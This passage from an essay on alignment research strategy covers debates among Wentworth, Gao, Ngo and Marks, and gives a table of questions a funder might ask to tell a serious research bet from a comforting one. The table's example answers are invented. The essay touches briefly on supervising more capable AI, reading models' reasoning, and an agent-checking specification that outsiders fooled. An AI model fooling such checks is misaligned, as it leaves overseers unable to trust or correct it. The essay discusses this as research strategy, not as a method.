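Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc and let them form a separate community. A later reviewer dismissed his diagnosis as "armchair psychologizing" and argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Leo Gao pointed out that most work in any field is poor. AI companies also made progress through work that looked shallow at first, and many academics ignored GPT-2, an early language model. Wentworth replied that the trouble in alignment is that the poor work is admired most. Gao answered that this had long been true of AI too.

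Gao's comparison shows that unimpressive-looking work can be a step forward, but not that any particular piece of alignment research is one. If people like Alice in Wentworth's story leave long-shot research when they see they are getting nowhere, those who stay have either found a way forward or failed to notice that they haven't, and outsiders can't tell which from their persistence.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise more capable AI, wrote the best reply to Ngo. He said he would probably have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change his approach if those choices had made things worse. But he didn't think Ngo had shown that they had. Today's AI systems could do a lot of damage and mostly don't, and people can read a rough record of their reasoning. Alignment research may deserve some of the credit. Marks also expects almost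 any progress on alignment to make AI more valuable, because many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults. Commercial benefits therefore don't prove the research was a mistake.

Ngo answered that most of the good news was luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. The second point is a fair warning, but it also limits his own case, and he says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He also withdrew one criticism of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, after commenters showed evidence that OpenAI had delayed publishing an influential paper. Ngo's history is more convincing as evidence that clever people can justify almost anything by its distant effects. He thinks the field is repeating this mistake by building automated alignment researchers, according to a list quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate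 its power*.

### Questions for telling a bet from a comfort

A funder can't see anyone's motives, but it can ask questions that are hard to answer well without having thought seriously about the odds of success. The table gives example answers, invented for the agent-checking team.

| Question | Answer that suggests a bet | Answer that suggests a comfort |
|---|---|---|
| What would make you quit? | "The chance of technical success falls below 4%" | "We would need to understand the problem better before saying" |
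| What odds do you give in public? | "10% for the research, 1.4% that it works in time and people use it" | "It's a promising direction" |
| Which other safeguards do you support? | "Audits and better tests, because we will probably fail" | "The checker will make those unnecessary" |
| When did you last change course? | "We dropped our first specification when outsiders fooled it" | "The plan was right from the start" |

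Some people and organisations behind long shots do well on these questions. Christiano publicly gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success and wants a pause on frontier algorithms. ARIA cancelled part of its own programme, and MIRI gave up its main research push and turned to policy. Conjecture is harder to judge because it has published little about its progress.

Researchers can also rehearse good answers, so a funder should look for changes of mind that require them to give something up. One participant in *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether AI could learn a natural concept of goodness, now thinks alignment is "much much easier" than they used to. For someone whose work matters most if alignment is hard, that change could weaken the case for their own work. A researcher who replaces each failed assumption with another that leads to the same project has given up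 nothing. Ngo suggests that people state in advance which beliefs a decision depends on, and say so publicly if those beliefs turn out to be wrong or they come to rely on different ones.

A bad answer is a reason to give less weight to the team's own estimates and more to outside tests. It doesn't show that the research is worthless, since people can take comfort in a project that is still worth funding. The funder should ask the same questions of people doing routine safety work, who may never have had to say what would make them stop.
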